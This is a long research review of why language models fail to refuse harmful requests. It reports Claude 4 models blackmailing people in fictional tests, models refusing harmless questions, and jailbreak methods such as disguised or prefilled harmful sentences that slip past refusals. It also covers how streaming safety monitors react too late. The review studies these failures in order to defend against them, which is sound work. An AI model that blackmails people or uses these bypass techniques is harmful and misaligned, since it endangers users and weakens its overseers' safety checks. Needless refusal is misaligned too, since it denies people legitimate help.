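After experiments at Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 models sometimes treated a fictional test as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI system in such a story would do. Nobody in these scenarios asks the model to blackmail anyone, but the scene makes blackmail a natural next event, much as an unfinished sentence makes a particular ending natural.

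To change that expectation, they trained a base model on invented documents before a short course of ordinary chat training. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Others were stories about AI systems that behave well, none of which involved blackmail or the other situations in the tests. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories that showed a character's reasoning and emotional balance cut bad behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone.

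The models trained on the documents also kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour. Presenting the same information as chat was less effective at teaching facts about the constitution. The researchers suggest that this is because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas chat examples could instead teach them that the assistant tends to make things up when asked about this topic.

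These results are good evidence that what a model has read about AI systems affects how it behaves as one. Marks and colleagues cite another experiment that supports this. Adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the first stage of training made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. Even so, 19% is a high rate of blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which features of the stories matter. They also found that a model's account of its own beliefs still differed from its account of Claude's, so it had not fully adopted the character it had learned about.

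Developers could also try to limit what any character is able to write. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* in July 2026, studies a method that confines knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses to separate parts of a model, which developers can switch off. If the method removes the knowledge completely, an implied request can't bring it out, whichever character the model writes as. The method would do little to prevent insults or fraud, which don't require specialist knowledge.

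### How far the tests cover implied requests

Maini and colleagues tested base models on implied requests by turning harmful requests into text for the model to complete. Tan and colleagues' harmful openings are similar, although many web passages lead toward abuse without implying a particular answer. Korbak and colleagues measured toxic text in general, and Kutasov and colleagues tested how models act in a dilemma.

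After safety fine-tuning their models, Maini and colleagues switched to testing them on standard sets of stated requests. Tan and colleagues' safety scores are for models without chat training. So the best evidence that this remedy works on implied requests comes from models before chat training or safety fine-tuning, and it doesn't include the comparison between a question and its unfinished version.

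The formula from the competing objectives view gives a rough idea of what might carry over. A fall from 44% to 11% cuts the odds of a harmful completion by a factor of about 6. If the same cut applied to the fragment that the reference model had 999 to 1 odds of continuing, and later safety training had the same effect as in the earlier example, the finished model would complete the fragment about 28% of the time instead of 71%. This estimate treats an average over many prompts as if it held for a single one, and assumes that the change in the first stage doesn't alter how well the later training works.

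To find out, researchers would need to give an ordinary model and a safety-pretrained one the same chat training, then test both on matched questions and fragments. If safety pretraining had only made the model more cautious in general, it should answer fewer harmful questions and complete fewer harmful fragments, but much of the gap between the two rates could remain. If safety pretraining had taught the model that many kinds of author would decline to finish a harmful sentence, the gap should shrink.

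## The view that the answer should be judged instead of the request

Competing objectives, missing examples and the character view are proposed explanations for why a model fails to refuse. A fourth view is about how to fix the problem. Its supporters think that a prompt often doesn't reveal what the user wants, so developers shouldn't rely on refusal as much as they do. They would train the model to keep harmful content out of its answer, whatever the prompt seems to imply.

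### When the prompt doesn't settle the intent

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, which announced a new kind of safety training for GPT-5, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a holiday show, doing a school project or building a bomb. In the technical paper of the same name, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave two versions of such a question to o3, an older OpenAI model trained to refuse. Both versions asked for the same electrical details, and neither mentioned a target or a wish to hurt anyone. o3 fully answered the version that read like an engineering calculation but refused the other, which was a plainer request for instructions.

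GPT-5's reply to the engineering version left out the numbers, explained why, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template with no values filled in. Yuan and colleagues don't show its reply to the plainer version, so the example is better evidence that the old training had a weakness than that the new training fixes it.

The general argument is that a licensed technician and a bomb-maker can send exactly the same words. A rule based only on the prompt has to treat them alike, so it either helps the bomb-maker or refuses the technician. Training on more refusal examples can't fix this, because the prompt doesn't reveal the sender's intent. Human readers also have trouble judging intent from a prompt. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) introduces a set of prompts that people labelled for intent, and describes many of them as inherently ambiguous. The researchers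 selected for difficult cases, though, so the set can't show how common such prompts are.

This argument is strongest for ambiguous requests, but a harmful sentence that breaks off just before the method usually isn't ambiguous. Judging the answer still helps there because the answer states what the prompt only implied. For example, a word filter that misses the question about the 2016 Olympics can still catch "Brasília" in the reply. Judging the answer helps least when the context makes innocent words harmful. Advice on peeling tape off wrapping paper reads the same whoever asks for it, so the judge has to read the conversation as well.

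### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI calls its method safe-completion training. Each training prompt belongs to a category of harm, such as privacy or illegal acts, and each category has a written policy on what a reply may contain. Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers add the policy to the prompt and have a model reason about it before answering, and another model filters out unsafe answers. They then train on the remaining reasoning and answers with the policy removed from the prompt, so the new model learns to apply the policy without being given it.

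The examples train the model to reply in three ways. It answers harmless questions fully. Where the policy restricts a subject without banning it, the model gives general guidance and leaves out operational detail. If it can't safely help with any part of the request, it declines, gives the reason and suggests a constructive alternative.

Reinforcement learning follows. One reward model scores each reply for safety, *s*, and another scores it for helpfulness, *h*, both from 0 to 1. Serious violations get a safety score of 0, and minor ones get something in between. A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a safer way to reach the user's goal. The reward is the product of the two scores:

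$$r = h \times s$$

Here is how that might work for a risky question, with invented scores.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harmful instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General guidance with one risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General guidance and a safe alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If OpenAI added the safety and helpfulness scores, the harmful instructions would earn 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so helpfulness could almost make up for harm. Multiplying them prevents that. It also means a bare refusal earns hardly more than the harmful instructions, so the method depends on the model trying better responses, which it learned to give during fine-tuning. On a harmless question, a full answer would score 1 on both, and a bare refusal would lose most of that reward, which discourages over-refusal.

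OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal acts, which now depends on whether a reply would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. But if the user states a harmful intention, the model should decline to give even general information. The request therefore still matters, although the method no longer relies on classifying every request correctly.

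### Comparisons with refusal training

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair both resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in design, data and general ability. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. A reasoning model sorted the prompts by intent, labelling them "dual-use" if the intent was unclear. It also checked the replies against the policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

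| Intent | Safety, controlled pair | Helpfulness of safe replies, controlled pair | Safety, GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | about the same | slightly higher | higher |
| Dual-use | higher | slightly higher | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | about the same | over 1 point higher | 10 points higher |

Safety on dual-use prompts improved in both pairs, as the argument about undecidable intent predicts. The 10-point gain on malicious prompts appears only for the released models, so it is probably due more to GPT-5's other improvements. Better-explained refusals could account for much of the rise in helpfulness on malicious prompts, because the scale gives 1 to a bare refusal and 2 to a reply that adds safety advice.

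The remaining failures were milder too. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On the main set of prompts, the shift toward milder harm also appeared when the researchers counted all replies, including safe ones, so it was not just the result of more mild failures.

Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. In the controlled pair of models, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

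OpenAI ran all of these tests on its own method, and outside results are less encouraging. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. It also phrased each dual-use request in five equivalent ways. On average, a model answered all five safely for only 53% of the requests, and for another 25%, whether the reply was safe depended on the wording. Most of the models came from companies other than OpenAI, so this average doesn't show how well safe-completion training works. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score for replies that were both safe and helpful, at only 0.56 out of 1.

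The same study casts doubt on whether general guidance is a safe middle course. The judge rated 58% of high-level answers on the original topic unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of replies that first recast the request as a safer task. Models may give high-level answers mainly to the riskiest requests, which would make those answers look worse than they are. Still, an answer without instructions can evidently reveal a useful mechanism or weak point. For prompts that include images, *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found that safe completions were rare in every model tested. The GPT-5 family did best, with an average of 7.9%.

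### Better detection or just more refusals

A model that refuses more harmful requests may have become better at telling them from harmless ones, or it may refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains, it describes an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Here the signal is a harmful request and the report is a refusal. If *H* is the share of harmful requests the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones it refuses, then

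$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Discriminability, *d′*, measures how well refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Response bias, *c*, gives the threshold's position, and a lower value means the model refuses more readily.

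Suppose a model refuses 69% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, and its developer tries two changes.

| Version | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Lower threshold | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Better discrimination | 93% | 7% | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Both changes raise the refusal rate on harmful requests to 93%, but one also makes the model refuse nearly a third of harmless requests. A test set of only harmful requests would not show this difference.

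Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this analysis to 13 models, keeping the requests fixed and varying the system prompt. Some prompts told the model to answer directly, for instance, and others to refuse anything that might enable harm. The average value of *c* was 0.55 with prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 with prompts that favoured refusal, and every model had a lower *c* with the refusal prompts. At a discriminability (*d′*) of 2.4, roughly the average, that shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also made models more likely to refuse, but *d′* stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

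Some kinds of system prompt changed discriminability, though the effects were smaller and less consistent. The choice of model affected it far more. Among the ten open-weight models, which all received the same 850 requests, *d′* ranged from about 1 to 3. The three leading commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual scores are very uncertain.

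Gupta and Tanwisuth measured refusals, but a model might recognise harm without refusing. They also counted a safe alternative as a failure to refuse, so their analysis is a poor test of safe completions.

A higher refusal rate on harmful requests can mean that a model detects harm better or that it has a lower threshold for refusing. In its account of GPT-6 Astra's development, OpenAI reports that the model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That could reflect a large gain in detection, but a model with a fixed discriminability of 2.4 could make the same jump by lowering its threshold. Its refusal rate for comparable harmless requests would then rise from about 1.5% to 15%. The specialist contexts that made models more compliant in Hung and colleagues' tests may also have moved the threshold, but those tests covered only harmful topics,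 so they can't show whether this happened.

A refusal threshold can move for reasons unrelated to harm. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a shift when researchers add a blank image. But a deliberate shift can be useful if it draws on information from outside the prompt. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to apply a stricter refusal boundary to users flagged as high risk. If the flags are accurate, the service can treat the technician and the bomb-maker differently even when they send the same words.

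Training can also improve a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) noticed that the refusals in safety datasets usually consist of a stock apology and an explanation. They fine-tuned base models on ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, using either the whole refusal or only the explanation as the response to the harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to blow up a balloon after training on whole refusals, but gave the steps after training on explanations alone.

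The Llama model properly answered 71% of harmless questions that look harmful, up from 39%, and still complied with only 2% of one set of harmful requests. Those figures imply that its *d′* rose from about 1.8 to 2.6. Mistral-7B properly answered 75% of the harmless questions, up from 49%, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 4%. Its *d′* increased only from about 2.3 to 2.4, so nearly all of its improvement came from a higher threshold for refusing. Kim and Kim think the stock apology teaches a model to react to alarming words, an explanation that fits the Llama results better than the Mistral results.

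### Rewarding harmful reasoning and safe answers

Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that a model's reasoning before it answers often just justifies a decision it has already made, although it ought to help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open-weight reasoning models. The models seldom reasoned about how to do the harmful thing, and when they did, their answers tended to be harmful too.

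Kim and Kumar therefore trained a model to explore the harmful reading and then answer safely. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the reasoning for being harmful, up to a cap, and the answer for being safe. On harmless prompts, they rewarded the model for being helpful. They wanted the model to work out what a harmful answer would involve so that it could tell whether the prompt really called for one.

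When the researchers added the two rewards together and applied the sum to every token, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless tasks, and the answers to those tasks became less helpful. The reasoning became less harmful when the researchers skipped examples whose answers were already perfectly safe. Training worked as intended only when the reasoning tokens and the answer tokens each received their own reward.

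The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless questions. The same starting model scored 0.892 when the researchers rewarded only the final answer, and 0.910 with the summed rewards. The measure is the quadratic mean of the two rates (the square root of the average of their squares). It penalizes uneven performance only lightly, so a model that refused everything would still score 0.71. The improvement is promising but modest, and it comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters.

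When the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text, SEAR also answered more safely than the model trained only on final answers. Their safety scores on one test set were 0.901 and 0.869, respectively. But the reasoning can contain harmful material, so a company would have to hide it from users, and anyone who ran an open-weight version could read it. Kim and Kumar also acknowledge that exploring the most harmful path may not be the best way to resolve an ambiguous request.

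### Checking the answer as the model writes it

A company can also judge the answer with a separate program. If the program checks only full replies, the company must either delay each reply until it has been checked or risk showing the user harmful text. Li, Sheng and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor, described in *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), to check a reply during generation. It reads the prompt and each new token, and stops the reply once it has labelled a set number of tokens as harmful.

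They trained it on about 29,000 prompts and replies with a label for every word. Another model first identified the harmful sentences, and the researchers labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. The monitor scored above 0.95 out of 1 on a measure that combines the accuracy of its alarms with the share of cases it catches. On average, it needed to read only the first 18% of a reply, and it caught more than 80% of harmful replies within the first 30%.

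The monitor stops a reply after a set number of suspicious tokens. When Li, Sheng and colleagues raised that number, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but the share of harmful replies caught fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a strict setting for children and a more tolerant one for customer service.

For an unfinished sentence, 18% may be too late. The harmful replies in the dataset average about 416 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, and the model may need only a dozen to complete a fragment. In an example from *ADTGuard* (2026), a similar monitor stopped a list of personal taunts at the 105th token, after the user had received four taunts. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) tries to act sooner by training a monitor to forecast whether the likely continuations are harmful, which suits implied requests well. A system could also hold back each sentence until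 a monitor approves it. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that works sentence by sentence and needs no change to the model it monitors.

A monitor that is independent of the model is convenient for a company that runs its own service, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the monitor. The developer can publish a filter alongside the model but can't make anyone use it, so any protection that has to come with every copy of the model must be in its parameters.

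A monitor can still help with that training. Li, Sheng and colleagues used its scores to focus preference optimisation on the most harmful tokens of a bad answer. Compared with the ordinary method, this raised the model's safety score for emotional harm from 2.6 to 7.2 out of 10, but lowered its score for physical harm from 5.7 to 3.9, which was no better than before any safety training.

### Does the pressure to continue remain?

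Safe-completion training changes what earns a reward, but the model still writes one token at a time. If a refusal-trained model finishes a harmful sentence because the ending is highly probable, a model trained on safe completions might do the same.

Uppaal and colleagues found a pattern that fits this objection. They showed each model the dual-use prompts that had drawn unsafe replies again and asked what kind of reply would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had originally written unsafe detail. Continuation pressure could explain the difference, but so could the wording of the question, since asking what kind of reply is appropriate invites more caution than asking for help. The prompts were also not designed as unfinished sentences, where continuation pressure should be greatest.

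Supporters of output-based training can reply that it penalises the harmful sentence itself. If a model completes the sentence and then refuses, its reply still contains unsafe text and should get a low safety score. A grader that only checked for a refusal might approve that reply.

They can also point out that many fragments have a harmless ending that fits the grammar, so a safe completion doesn't have to interrupt the sentence. The reference model refuses the earlier fragment only once in a thousand tries, but suppose it also gives a harmless ending 5% of the time. With the same reward gap and KL penalty as before, training multiplies the odds of a rewarded reply over a harmful one by about 403. If only refusals get the higher reward, the trained model still gives the harmful ending about 68% of the time. If harmless endings get it too, that falls to about 4%.

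The 5% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. A lead-in to a method for an openly harmful act may have almost no natural harmless ending, in which case the model must again choose between finishing the sentence and breaking it off. Yuan and colleagues report their results by the user's intent, not by the form of the prompt, so they don't show how often a model trained this way completes a lead-in harmlessly.

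## Whether the pull to finish a sentence causes harmful completions

So far, "continuation pressure" has meant only that some text is more probable than other text. This describes the model's output but doesn't explain why a refusal came late or not at all. A process inside the model may favor continuing the sentence strongly enough to override a refusal that would otherwise have started. Or the model may have continued because no refusal was about to start.

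If the competing objectives view is right, researchers should be able to find the pull to finish a sentence, and weakening it should make the model refuse earlier. If the coverage view is right, weakening the pull should change what the model writes but seldom make it refuse, because it never learned to refuse such prompts. The character view makes no clear prediction. Its supporters deny that the model has a goal of continuing text, but a component can make the next word more probable without any goal.

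### How researchers look for a cause inside a model

A language model is a stack of layers. At every token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, which each layer uses and adds to. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons process the information at a single position. Llama-2-7B, a fairly small model, has about a thousand heads and several hundred thousand neurons.

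Researchers can record all of this activity, but a component that is active during refusals may not contribute to them. To test whether it does, they change only that component's activity while the model runs and see whether the output changes. Ablation switches the component off, usually by setting its activity to zero, and scaling multiplies its activity by some factor. Since any disturbance might change the output, careful researchers also alter randomly chosen components for comparison.

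Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore substitutes 30 million features for the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Only a few features are active on any token, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or the start of a new sentence. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features strengthened or weakened which others in producing the next token.

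One of their harmless examples is an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Haiku completes it with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capital cities to favour Austin. Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers checked it by intervening on Haiku itself. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model wrote "Sacramento", so it had evidently inferred Texas from the original sentence, which didn't name the state.

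### A refusal at the start of a new sentence

Lindsey and colleagues used the same method on a harmful prompt, in which they asked Haiku how to make a weapon they didn't name. Haiku had to put the name together from letters, so the request was partly encoded as well as implied. It wrote the name, gave one sentence of rough instructions, then started a new sentence with "However" and refused to go into detail. When they asked the question plainly, Haiku refused from the first word.

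When the question was asked plainly, features for the weapon and the verb together activated features for making that weapon. Those activated features for dangerous requests, which led to a refusal. When the question was disguised, this did not happen. Separate features each promoted one part of the weapon's name, and nothing combined them into the idea of the weapon before the model had written the word. The model even misspelled the ending about one time in ten. It therefore failed at first because it did not recognise the subject, and continuation pressure played no part.

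The model also didn't refuse once it had written the weapon's name. Two features related to harmful requests or refusals were active at that point, but at only about 30% and 10% of their levels when the question was asked plainly. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the model hadn't yet connected the weapon with the request for instructions. To test this, they strengthened a feature for making the weapon to ten times the level it reached later in the reply, which could produce an immediate refusal. Strengthening features for the weapon in general never raised the chance of a refusal above 6%. Because the tenfold intervention was very strong, the test shows that supplying the missing connection can trigger a refusal, but not how much the connection matters at normal levels.

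Haiku then began its answer by restating the request, and the features for making the weapon rose to about 80% of their level on the plain question. It now had the information it needed to refuse, but had only about a 5% chance of starting a refusal. One word later, about 30% of completions still avoided giving the instructions, for instance by mentioning a vague class of materials and using the next clause to decline to say more. Once the model had named a specific material, it almost always kept listing materials until the clause or sentence ended.

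The model's chance of switching to a refusal closely followed the grammar. Mid-sentence, it was most likely to switch where a refusal could be part of the sentence, and least likely in the middle of a list. Autoregressive consistency, the tendency to keep extending the same kind of reply, can't explain this pattern alone, because it should also have kept the answer going after the sentence ended.

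The attribution graph showed features for a new sentence combining with features for harmful requests to produce "However". When Lindsey and colleagues set the new-sentence features to zero and held the model's attention fixed, the model mostly dropped "However" and refused directly. When they let its attention change as well, it kept answering. The start of a sentence therefore seems to enable the refusal by changing what the model attends to, an effect that attribution graphs don't trace. They also predicted that the model would refuse later if it didn't reach a new sentence. When they discouraged it from ending its first sentence, the attack became somewhat more effective.

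This is good evidence that the sentence boundary affects the refusal. The evidence that grammar delayed the refusal mid-sentence is less direct, because it comes mostly from the probabilities of possible next words. A stronger test would be to weaken the features that favour a grammatical continuation and check whether the refusal comes sooner. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes the behaviour with suitable caution as "partially caused by a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms".

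The case also counts against one defence of the character view, that a model might treat a harmful sentence as the user's words and finish it, then refuse only when the assistant's reply begins. Here the whole sentence was part of the assistant's reply, and "However" qualified something the assistant had just written. But this is a single prompt, and slight changes to its wording made an early refusal very likely. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes.

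### When the model has begun to refuse

A month later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) described a variant of the disguised prompt that Haiku refused at once. The verb had little weight in the graph, which suggested that changing it wouldn't change the reply. To test this, the researchers asked how to detect the weapon instead of how to make it. Haiku refused this harmless question too, writing that it doesn't give advice about creating weapons. When the weapon's name was spelled normally, Haiku answered the question.

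According to the graph, the mistaken word "creating" came from the idea of the weapon together with features for refusing. After the opening words of a refusal, Haiku had to name what it was refusing, and making the weapon was a natural candidate. When the researchers strongly suppressed the features for naming the weapon, Haiku declined to help identify "specific individuals or groups", which it does refuse to do but which was unrelated to the prompt. When they suppressed the features for refusing, Haiku completed the sentence with an accurate description of the question.

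Anthropic concludes that "grammatical coherence cuts both ways". If this is right, the pull to finish a sentence leads a model to complete whichever sentence it has begun, whether an answer or a refusal, so it can contribute to over-refusal as well as to harmful completions.

Coherence explains how the sentence continued, but not why Haiku started to refuse. When the researchers traced the harmful-request features back, they mostly reached error nodes, the parts of the model's activity that the substitute fails to reproduce. The odd spelling may have resembled attacks from Haiku's safety training, but they found no direct evidence of that. They also ask readers to treat the post's results as preliminary.

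### Attention heads that favour continuing or refusing

A case study can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often it matters. *JailbreakLens* (2024) looked more broadly, at five models and seven kinds of jailbreak, and found that the attacks strengthened components that favour agreeing and weakened those that favour refusing. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such components in one kind of attack, which makes the harmful answer seem already under way. It studied Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using three public sets of harmful requests.

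They began with path patching, in which researchers copy the activity of one head from one run of the model into another. One run used a prompt that the model refuses, and the other used the same words arranged as an attack. They scored each head with

$$\Delta = D(P_{\text{refused}} \,\|\, P_{\text{attack}}) - D(P_{\text{refused}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}})$$

where *D* is the KL divergence and each *P* is a set of next-token probabilities. They describe copying heads from the attack run into the refused run. But a head with no effect would then leave the refused run unchanged, the last term would be zero, and the useless head would get the highest possible score. The formula makes sense if they copied in the other direction, so that a high score means the head moved the attacked model back toward refusing. The description probably contains a slip, which matters little here because a separate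 test decided what each head does.

In that test, the researchers switched off the ten highest-scoring heads one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the attack success rate rose without it, and a continuation head if the rate fell. They then switched off several heads of one type together. The table shows the attack success rates for Llama.

| Test set | No change | Three safety heads off | Three continuation heads off | Three random heads off |
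|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 34.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

Some of this result follows from how the researchers labeled the heads. If a safety head is one whose removal raises the success rate, then removing safety heads will raise it, at least on the prompts used for labeling. Random heads are also a weak comparison, because nobody chose them for having a large effect. Among any ten influential heads, removing some would probably raise the rate and removing others would probably lower it.

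Deng and colleagues labelled and tested their attention heads on the same three sets of prompts. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies how models handle repeated names, shows how to avoid this problem. The researchers chose their heads on one set of prompts and measured the effect on another that shared no names or sentence templates with the first.

Amplifying the heads is a fairer test, because amplifying a head may not have the opposite effect of removing it. On AdvBench, amplifying three safety heads cut the attack success rate on Llama from 16.0% to 4.4%, while amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%. The rates changed in the same directions on the other two sets. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that removing heads linked to refusal weakened refusals more than removing random heads did, which gives some independent support for safety heads.

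Removing many attention heads can break a model. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), a Qwen model gave vague or confused replies to 46% of prompts after researchers switched off 200 heads. Such damage is unlikely to explain the Llama results, because Deng and colleagues removed only three heads.

The continuation heads clearly don't fully explain the harmful replies, though. Removing three of them cut the odds of a harmful reply by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8, depending on the test set, so most of the attacks that had worked still worked. Other heads or neurons may also push the model to finish the sentence, or the remaining attacks may succeed for a different reason.

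### A defence that uses both kinds of head

Deng and colleagues turned the contest between the heads into a defence, which they call Head Competition Steering. For every token, they run the model three times: once normally, once with the safety heads amplified and once with the continuation heads amplified. Each run produces a logit for every possible next token, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They combine the scores as

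$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{cont}})$$

and choose the token with the highest result. The number α sets the strength of the steering.

The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so steering changes the log-odds of refusing. Suppose the first word of a refusal scores 4 points below the next word of a harmful answer, which gives the refusal a probability of about 2% if these are the only options. The refusal trails by 2 points when the safety heads are amplified and by 5 when the continuation heads are amplified. Steering with an α of 2 adds twice this 3-point difference to the refusal's score, so the refusal leads by 2 points and has a probability of about 88%.

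The next table compares the defence with ordinary safety tuning (here, supervised fine-tuning) and with the same kind of steering applied to random heads. The instruction-following scores are from IFEval, a standard test.

| Model | Version | JailbreakBench attacks | MaliciousInstruct attacks | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original | 26.0% | 58.0% | 31.6% |
| | Safety tuning | 8.0% | 10.0% | 26.3% |
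| | Steering, random heads | 24.0% | 53.0% | 28.8% |
| | Steering, chosen heads | 11.0% | 10.0% | 29.8% |
| | Distilled | 9.0% | 12.0% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Original | 36.0% | 68.0% | 72.5% |
| | Safety tuning | 18.0% | 11.0% | 59.2% |
| | Steering, random heads | 30.0% | 67.0% | 65.1% |
| | Steering, chosen heads | 9.0% | 7.0% | 61.6% |
| | Distilled | 8.0% | 5.0% | 71.9% |

Steering with the chosen heads worked far better than steering with random ones. It was about as safe as ordinary safety tuning on Llama and safer on Qwen, but it lowered Qwen's instruction-following score by 10.9 points. Steering with random heads lowered that score by 7.4 points, so most of the damage seems to come from this way of steering rather than from weakening continuation in particular.

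Running the model three times for every token takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also distilled the defence by training an ordinary copy of each model to reproduce the steered model's token probabilities on AdvBench prompts. The copies need only one run per token, were about as safe as the steered models, and recovered almost all the lost ability to follow instructions. The researchers suggest that the copies follow instructions better because steering at every token makes the text less stable. The result is promising for developers, but it is weak evidence about what causes harmful completions, because the copies may have learned to refuse in some other way.

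The defence probably looks somewhat better than it would on new prompts. The researchers compared four values of α on the same two test sets they used for their reported results, and Llama's MaliciousInstruct rate ranged from 9% to 28% across those values. The general tests also don't measure over-refusal, so part of the improvement could come from the model refusing more readily in general.

The length of the replies is a bigger problem for establishing cause. Deng and colleagues stopped every reply after 32 tokens, roughly one sentence, reasoning that a model usually shows early on whether it will refuse or continue. But many models refuse only after the sentence ends, so a reply that would have turned into a refusal at the 40th token looks the same as one that would have stayed harmful to the end. The experiment therefore can't show whether continuation heads prevent refusals or only delay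 them, and continuation pressure should explain delays best.

### Choosing the heads without looking at refusals

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) avoids the circular labels and studies multiple-choice questions, where the pull is toward giving a letter instead of finishing a sentence. Llama-3.1-8B refused some open-ended questions about hazardous knowledge in at least six of ten attempts, but almost never refused the same questions when it had to pick an option.

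The researchers ranked attention heads by how strongly each pushed toward the answer letters, without considering refusals. They switched off the top ten and tested the model on held-out questions. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 77% to 65%, and the probability of the word that usually opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. Switching off random heads from the same layers changed little.

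That is cleaner evidence that requiring one kind of output can suppress a refusal, but the effect is small. The chance of a refusal stayed far below its level on the open-ended questions, and in Qwen3-8B refusals didn't return at all. Some increase is also unsurprising, because probabilities add up to one and making the letters less likely must make something else more likely.

Another result suggests that crowding out is only part of the explanation. In Llama, an internal signal associated with refusal was already about three times weaker for the multiple-choice questions early in the network. The answer heads are near the end, and information passes through the layers in order, so those heads can't have weakened the earlier signal. The format seems both to reduce the push toward refusing and to add a push toward answering. In the formula for training with a KL penalty, that would be like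 a smaller reward gap and higher odds of continuing.

### Neurons tied to the end of a sentence

Kim and colleagues come closest to testing continuation pressure on unfinished harmful sentences, where it should matter most. They looked for termination neurons and continuation neurons in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Gemma-3-4B. The activity of termination neurons correlates with sentence-ending punctuation. To find continuation neurons, they instructed the models either to keep writing without ending the sentence or to stop as soon as a request was harmful. They selected the neurons that were active only under the first instruction, less than 1% of the total.

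When Kim and colleagues raised the scaling factor for the termination neurons from 0.25 to 2, the models refused immediately more often and produced less harmful text. At a factor of 4, refusals became less common again and the models wrote unrelated text. Strengthening the continuation neurons produced more harmful replies. In a third test, they strengthened the neurons that were active only under the instruction to stop, and refusals increased only slightly. They think this happened because both instructions involve the idea of ending a sentence, so the comparison removed the neurons that mattered.

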